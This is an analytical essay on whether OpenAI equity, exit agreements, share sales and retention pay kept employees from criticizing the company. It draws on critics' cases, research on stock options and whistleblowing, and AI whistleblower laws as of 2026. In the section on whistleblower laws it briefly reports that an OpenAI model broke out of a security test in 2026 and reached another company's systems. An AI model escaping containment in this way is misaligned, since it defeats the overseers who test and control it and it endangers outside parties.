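Suppose two former employees each had $3 million in units and $200,000 in other savings. The first sold nothing, while the second sold $2 million in units in late 2024 and kept $1.6 million after federal tax. If the unit price then fell by 30%, the first would lose $900,000, or 28% of their wealth, and the second would lose $300,000, or about 11%. The second would also depend less on OpenAI's permission for any further sale.

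We do not know how much the signers had sold, so we cannot test this explanation properly. The timing fits, because the letter and the brief appeared four months after a large share sale in December 2024. But OpenAI also published its conversion plan that month, and nobody could have opposed the plan before then.

Earlier equity sales don't explain the two cases with the best financial evidence. Markov still had a large fraction of his savings in OpenAI. Kokotajlo joined in 2022, so his first units probably vested in 2023, and he may never have qualified for a sale before he resigned. The 85% figure also suggests that he had sold very little of his equity.

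### Rival employers and other rewards

OpenAI responded to the brief partly by pointing out that some of the signers now worked at Anthropic. This was a fair point, because employees of a competitor may own equity in it, and they have colleagues and customers who would be happy to see OpenAI in difficulty. Markov, one of the signers at Anthropic, mentioned only his OpenAI holding when he described what he might lose.

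Whether he would have lost money overall depends on the size of both holdings, which Goldman did not report. Suppose he had $2 million in OpenAI equity and $1 million in Anthropic equity. If Musk's victory cut OpenAI's value by 30%, he would lose $600,000, and Anthropic's value would have to rise by 60% to make up for it. A rise that large is implausible because OpenAI's other competitors would share the benefit. If he instead had $500,000 in OpenAI and $5 million in Anthropic, a 3% rise in Anthropic's value would be enough.

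Coxon, by contrast, held equity in OpenAI while criticizing work at Anthropic, so he might have benefited from trouble at Anthropic alone. But he blamed competition across the industry and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which suggests that he was not trying to hurt a rival of OpenAI.

Critics could also gain money or status from people who agreed with them. simeon_c suggested raising money to repay part of Kokotajlo's loss and encourage others to follow his example. Another user argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leading position in AI safety. In the AI safety community, refusing to sign could help a career. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, and his work attracts more attention if people take his warnings seriously.

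In April 2024, Kokotajlo expected to lose $1.7 million, while any prestige he might gain was uncertain. He also wrote that he was a bit scared of media attention. There is more reason to suspect later critics of seeking prestige, because they had seen how admirers treated him and knew that he had kept his units.

OpenAI had another reason to question the brief, because the outcome the twelve wanted would also have been a victory for Musk, who owned a competitor and had tried to buy OpenAI two months earlier. OpenAI says it had also rejected a previous offer from him to merge it into Tesla, his car company.

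But several of the signers had reached their views without Musk. Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed an open letter in June 2024 asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. The NZ Herald reported that the law professor Lawrence Lessig was already representing the group for free. Musk filed the federal lawsuit two months later, and Lessig then represented the twelve in it. The letter to the attorneys general also asked for nothing that would have given Musk control of OpenAI. Wanting the same court order as Musk does not show that the critics shared his motives, though he had an obvious commercial use for the order.

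### Why sincerity is not accuracy

A costly statement is evidence of sincerity because people are less likely to pay for a belief they do not hold. Suppose we think at first that a critic is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking some private advantage. If 20% of sincere critics would give up most of their wealth to speak, but only 1% of the others would, then a critic who does so is about 95% likely to be sincere. Signing a letter at little personal risk tells us less. If 60% of sincere critics and 30% of the others would sign, a signature raises the probability only from 50% to 67%. (All these percentages are invented.)

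Giving up money does not show that a critic is right, because a sincere person who is wrong about AI feels just as sure and will give up as much. Kokotajlo once predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, then changed his forecast to 2027 after seeing how fast AI was improving. He was presumably sincere both times. Ho's advice was costly to give, but colleagues who took it and sold in the August 2026 buyback missed the higher price of November. He may still be right about what happens after a listing.

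High financial costs can even select for mistaken beliefs. If hundreds of employees each estimate the danger, those with the highest estimates will be the most willing to sacrifice their equity. Some of them will have noticed something their colleagues missed, while others will have overestimated the danger. But someone with $1.7 million at stake has a good reason to check their thinking before acting, so a sacrifice may still count slightly in favor of the belief behind it.

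Documents and other witnesses are much better evidence on particular facts than a critic's willingness to lose money. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a joint safety board. Some OpenAI staff believed that the version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft's spokesperson denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity makes it unlikely that he invented the story, but he was repeating what others had told him, and they could have been mistaken. The companies' test records could show which model Microsoft used and whether the board approved the tests.

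## How much did equity deter others from speaking?

Equity almost certainly kept some current and former OpenAI employees quiet, but nobody can say how many. People rarely record a decision to stay silent, and outsiders can't tell whether they were afraid, busy or happy with the company. Many were probably happy, given that 97% of staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023, and two years later holders sold only about two-thirds of the equity that OpenAI had authorized for sale.

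Equity can also keep people quiet by changing what they think. Someone with $5 million in stock has a reason to find the company's arguments convincing, and may sincerely agree with them without feeling afraid.

Several other causes would produce the same silence. Confidentiality agreements may let former employees give an opinion but not the evidence for it, and critics may worry about finding another job at a leading AI company. Immigration status can also discourage people from speaking. A worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. OpenAI has not published how many of its employees depend on such visas. Some people keep quiet out of loyalty to friends who still work at OpenAI.

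Silence is also common where employees have little equity to lose. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that 33% said fear of consequences would prevent them from reporting problems at work. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject, but the figure suggests that many OpenAI employees would have kept quiet even if the company had paid them entirely in cash.

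### What staff have said

Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2023, wrote on X in May 2024 that he had signed the company's exit agreement, which included a promise never to criticize it, only to avoid losing his vested equity. His account explains why he signed, but not how much he would otherwise have said during the following year.

Another former employee wrote to OpenAI in late May 2024, after the company had announced that it would not enforce most of those promises. He asked whether it would ever exclude people from share sales or force them to sell. Until he had answers, he wrote, he and others could not feel "safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity." He had received no reply when he shared the email with CNBC, and OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries. The company's announcement had clearly not ended his fear, but the fear did not keep him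 from going to a journalist anonymously.

Some staff complained openly inside the company. CNBC saw a message that a resigning employee had posted in one of OpenAI's main Slack channels. He tagged Altman and wrote that his trust in the leadership had been "completely broken." He presumably still had vested equity, but complaining to colleagues was less likely to hurt its price than giving an interview.

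On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI. VentureBeat reported that five of these were former employees who gave their names, while four current and two former employees signed anonymously.

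No current OpenAI employee signed by name, as TechRepublic noted, but Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, did. DeepMind's parent company is publicly traded, so its staff can usually sell vested shares without asking permission. That difference may have mattered, but one signatory is far too few to show it, and the two employers may also treat internal critics differently.

The anonymous signers at OpenAI could have been protecting their equity, their jobs or both. Hilton thought the company deserved credit for changing its non-disparagement policy, but said staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

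The fear of dismissal became more understandable in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Dent (2026) wrote in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they warned their dismissals could have a chilling effect on colleagues.

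The public cannot easily check either account. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Colleagues may know a little more, but they still have to guess what would get them fired. Even if OpenAI's reasons were genuine, a cautious employee might decide it was safer to avoid outside researchers.

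Current staff still argue with their leaders. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to describe one such dispute, days before the three former employees published their letter. Equity doesn't rule out this kind of criticism and may even encourage it, because an employee who wants the stock to do well has a reason to correct a bad decision before outsiders hear about it.

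### Before and after May 2024

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not cancel vested units or enforce most non-disparagement promises. This allows a rough test of deterrence, because if the threat of losing equity had kept many critics quiet, more of them should have spoken afterward. Individual posts and interviews are too scattered to count reliably, so the table includes only joint public statements that former employees signed by name.

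| | Year before the announcement | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Critical joint statements | None known | The Right to Warn letter, the court brief of April 2025 and the letter to the attorneys general |
| Named former employees who signed at least one | 0 | 18 |

The announcement probably contributed to this increase. Hilton, for example, signed the Right to Warn letter twelve days later. But seven of the ten former employees who signed the letter to the attorneys general had left OpenAI in 2024, so they were still on its staff for at least seven months of the year before the announcement. During that time, unlike Hilton, they had no exit agreement to break, but they could have lost their jobs for criticizing the company publicly.

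Page Hedley left before the units existed. So Hilton and Nisan Stiennon, who left in 2020, are the only signers of that letter whom an exit agreement could have held back for most or all of the earlier year.

A good deal else changed at the same time:

- Two of the three statements opposed the conversion plan, which OpenAI published only in December 2024.
- OpenAI disbanded its team on long-term AI risks in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." More people with safety concerns were now outside the company.
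- Journalists and politicians were watching. Senators wrote to Altman that summer about the exit agreements, and so did Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress. Any punishment of a critic would have attracted attention.
- Former employees had a lawyer working for free, and Musk's lawsuit gave them a court to address.
- OpenAI gave former staff better access to share sales in June 2024 and held a large sale that December.

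With so many changes, we cannot attribute the whole increase to the announcement. The small number of critics afterward is more informative. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and more than 2,000 a year later, not counting those who had already left, but only 18 former employees signed a joint statement. If the exit agreements had been the main thing silencing a large group of critics, we would expect more of them to have come forward.

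However, the announcement did not remove every financial pressure. Some senior people may still have had mutual non-disparagement agreements, and OpenAI kept its influence over share sales. Former staff also still owned equity and could hope its price would rise. We can therefore learn something from the test about the effect of threatening to cancel equity, but very little about the effect of owning valuable OpenAI stock.

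### Research on stock options and whistleblowing

Accounting researchers have studied whether stock keeps employees quiet at other companies. The best-known study, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), examined American companies whose shareholders had sued them over false financial reports. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 firms from 1996 to 2011. The control group was companies with no alleged violation, drawn from a database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

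Posner (2016) gives the main results. While they were misreporting, companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in the control group. The same companies had granted 2.17% before the violations began, and granted 1.67% after the public learned of them. Companies with a whistleblower had also given their staff fewer options:

| Misreporting companies | Options granted during the violation | Options employees held |
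|---|---|---|
| With an employee whistleblower | 1.37% of shares | 3.47% of shares |
| Without one | 2.44% of shares | 6.14% of shares |

Companies without a whistleblower thus granted 78% more options. This figure compares amounts of options, not the chances that someone spoke up, so it does not mean that options reduced whistleblowing by 78%. The number of whistleblowers was also small. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) notes that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies, and that the researchers could study only companies that got caught. If options silenced everyone at a company, its fraud might never have entered the data.

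Call and colleagues described their own evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed, found the results puzzling in several respects and thought further research had to rule out other explanations. For instance, a fast-growing company might grant many options because it is short of cash and misreport because investors expect too much of it. Option grants and misreporting would then rise together even if no manager granted options to keep employees quiet.

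Later studies have tested related ideas rather than repeating the original study. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that when ordinary employees held more options, companies did more to make their earnings look better, for example by giving customers overly generous credit or producing too many goods. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker at those with more independent boards. This supports the idea that equity influences people below the executive level, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone reported wrongdoing.

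*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes an experiment that gave a weaker result. In it, 211 people who had received options from an employer read about a manager, paid mostly in options, who discovers that a superior is inflating the company's profits. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report it through an anonymous hotline. Their average was 5.69, compared with 5.85 in a control group of 216 salaried employees.

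The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Given the spread of the answers, options could have lowered the average by almost half a point or raised it slightly. The control group was imperfect because 57% of its members had held options at some time. Telling a researcher that you would use an anonymous hotline is also much easier than publicly criticizing your employer.

The timing and value of the options mattered more in this experiment. Participants' intention to report was highest, at 6.04, when some of their options would vest the next day and were already worth exercising. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose may want to stop a fraud before it does more damage. They also found a less admirable reason, since 65% of participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, which would be illegal insider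 trading. OpenAI staff could not have sold so quickly, because they had to wait for a company-approved sale.

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes another experiment, which compared managers who held restricted stock with managers who could sell freely. It suggests that restricted stock can make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when large rewards are available, but can discourage them when there are none. OpenAI equity resembles restricted stock in that holders can't sell it freely, and nobody pays a reward for criticizing a company's structure.

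The evidence that money can encourage whistleblowing is stronger. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had revealed 17% of them. Employees revealed 41% in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) also found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made people more likely to report lawbreaking.

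These findings make it likely that money affects some decisions at OpenAI too, but accounting fraud differs from a charity's restructuring because fraud is secret and illegal. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by about 20% in the two days around the revelation, so a whistleblower with $1 million in stock could expect to lose about $200,000. Former employees who opposed the conversion were arguing about a public plan, and one more signature would hardly have changed the price of OpenAI equity. They therefore had less financial reason to stay silent, unless they feared retaliation.

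Whistleblowers in fraud cases may also speak to avoid legal liability. Dyck and colleagues found that this motive seemed relevant in 35% of the cases where the employee's name was known. OpenAI's critics lacked this motive because nobody risked prosecution for failing to object to the company's new structure.

But OpenAI's staff held a much larger stake, about 25% of the company's shares in 2026, according to WIRED. Employees at the misreporting companies without a whistleblower held options on about 6%. The research probably applies better to an OpenAI employee who discovers a hidden safety failure than to the debate over nonprofit control, because revealing the failure could hurt the stock.

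### Ten million dollars sold and ten million unsold

The conversion increased the amount that many employees could lose, because it removed the profit cap and the company kept growing. Share sales reduced it by turning part of their equity into money that OpenAI could not take away.

Suppose an early researcher has $20 million in vested equity and $200,000 in other savings. If they sell half the equity and pay 20% in federal tax, they get $8 million in cash and keep $10 million in stock. The table compares the researcher before and after the sale with a newer colleague who has $2 million in equity and the same savings but cannot sell yet. It values unsold stock after the same tax.

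| | Total wealth | Wealth if the unsold stock becomes worthless | Times wealth is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher before the sale | $16.2 million | $0.2 million | 6.3 |
| Researcher after the sale | $16.2 million | $8.2 million | 1.0 |
| Newer colleague | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | 3.2 |

If each halving of wealth hurts about equally, losing the unsold stock would hurt the researcher about six times as much before the sale as after it. The newer colleague has a fifth as much unsold stock as the researcher has after the sale, but losing it would hurt the colleague about three times as much. By this measure, equity should deter recent employees more than wealthy veterans who have already sold, even though the veterans have more dollars at stake. OpenAI's two-year holding rule also kept recent employees out of the October 2025 sale.

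Selling stock only briefly reduced how much the veterans could lose by speaking out. OpenAI's share price roughly doubled in the year after that sale, so the researcher's remaining $10 million in stock would have grown to about $20 million. That is as much as they held before the sale, but they could now lose all of it and still be rich.

Cash should therefore make people more willing to speak, but it could also make them less interested in doing so. A researcher with $8 million in cash might retire, start a company or leave criticism of OpenAI to others. The best test would compare the public statements of the more than 600 people who sold shares in October 2025 with those of similar colleagues who did not. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because OpenAI has not published the sellers' names.

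### Retention pay

Money they have yet to earn may be a stronger reason for current staff to keep quiet, because they usually lose it if they resign or are fired. In August 2025, OpenAI gave some employees one-time bonuses worth millions of dollars, Moneywise reported. OpenAI was competing with Meta's nine-figure offers at the time, so it had a business reason to pay more.

An employee who must stay at OpenAI to collect a $2 million award in eight equal quarterly payments would lose $1.5 million if dismissed after two. They would normally lose all their unvested stock as well. OpenAI's May 2024 promise would not prevent these losses, since it covered only vested equity.

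Retention pay can discourage criticism even if nobody designed it to. But it stops doing so once the last payment arrives, and it does not affect people who have already left. It may therefore delay public criticism rather than prevent it.

### Whistleblower laws in late 2026

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law written for AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law mostly protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, so many warnings about AI are not covered. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government.

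| Law or bill | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's whistleblower law | Some dangers to the public as well as violations of law | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of law and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Introduced May 2025; still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
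| Amendment to the annual defense bill | Nearly the same, with contractors included | Introduced June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Its own whistleblower protections | Draft in August 2026 |
| Bill on Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whistleblowers | Wrongdoing at workplaces under the FTC's jurisdiction | Introduced October 2026 |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support from both parties. Grassley introduced it, and 22 groups backed it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect staff who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay (LegisLetter's *S. 1792*). It would also limit private arbitration, which OpenAI's old exit agreement required for most disputes.

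Double back pay might not be enough to reassure an OpenAI employee. Moneywise reported base salaries above $500,000 for some technical jobs there. If a court counted only salary, someone earning $500,000 who spent a year out of work would receive about $1 million, less than the $1.5 million in stock that the average OpenAI employee received in 2025. The award would be much larger if the court also counted lost equity.

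The FTC bill could cover more kinds of wrongdoing. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes it as protecting disclosures about current and former workplaces. The FTC has authority over most businesses but generally not over charities, so the bill might protect a report about OpenAI's for-profit company more clearly than one about its Foundation. Newsroom America reported that House leaders also scheduled a separate bill, on whistleblowers at contractors, for November 30.

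Past experience gives some reason to doubt all these protections. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate reform law that followed the Enron scandal, changed how often employees exposed fraud. Their data ended only two years after Congress passed the law, which may have been too soon to see a change. But 82% of the named employee whistleblowers in their study said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A right to sue may not do much to reassure an employee who expects the same treatment.

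Even the broadest of these proposals would do little for someone who objected to the conversion itself. California's general whistleblower law would have protected an employee who reasonably believed that the conversion broke charity law and reported it to the state's attorney general. An employee who took the same complaint to a newspaper, or who thought the plan was legal but wrong, would have had much less protection.
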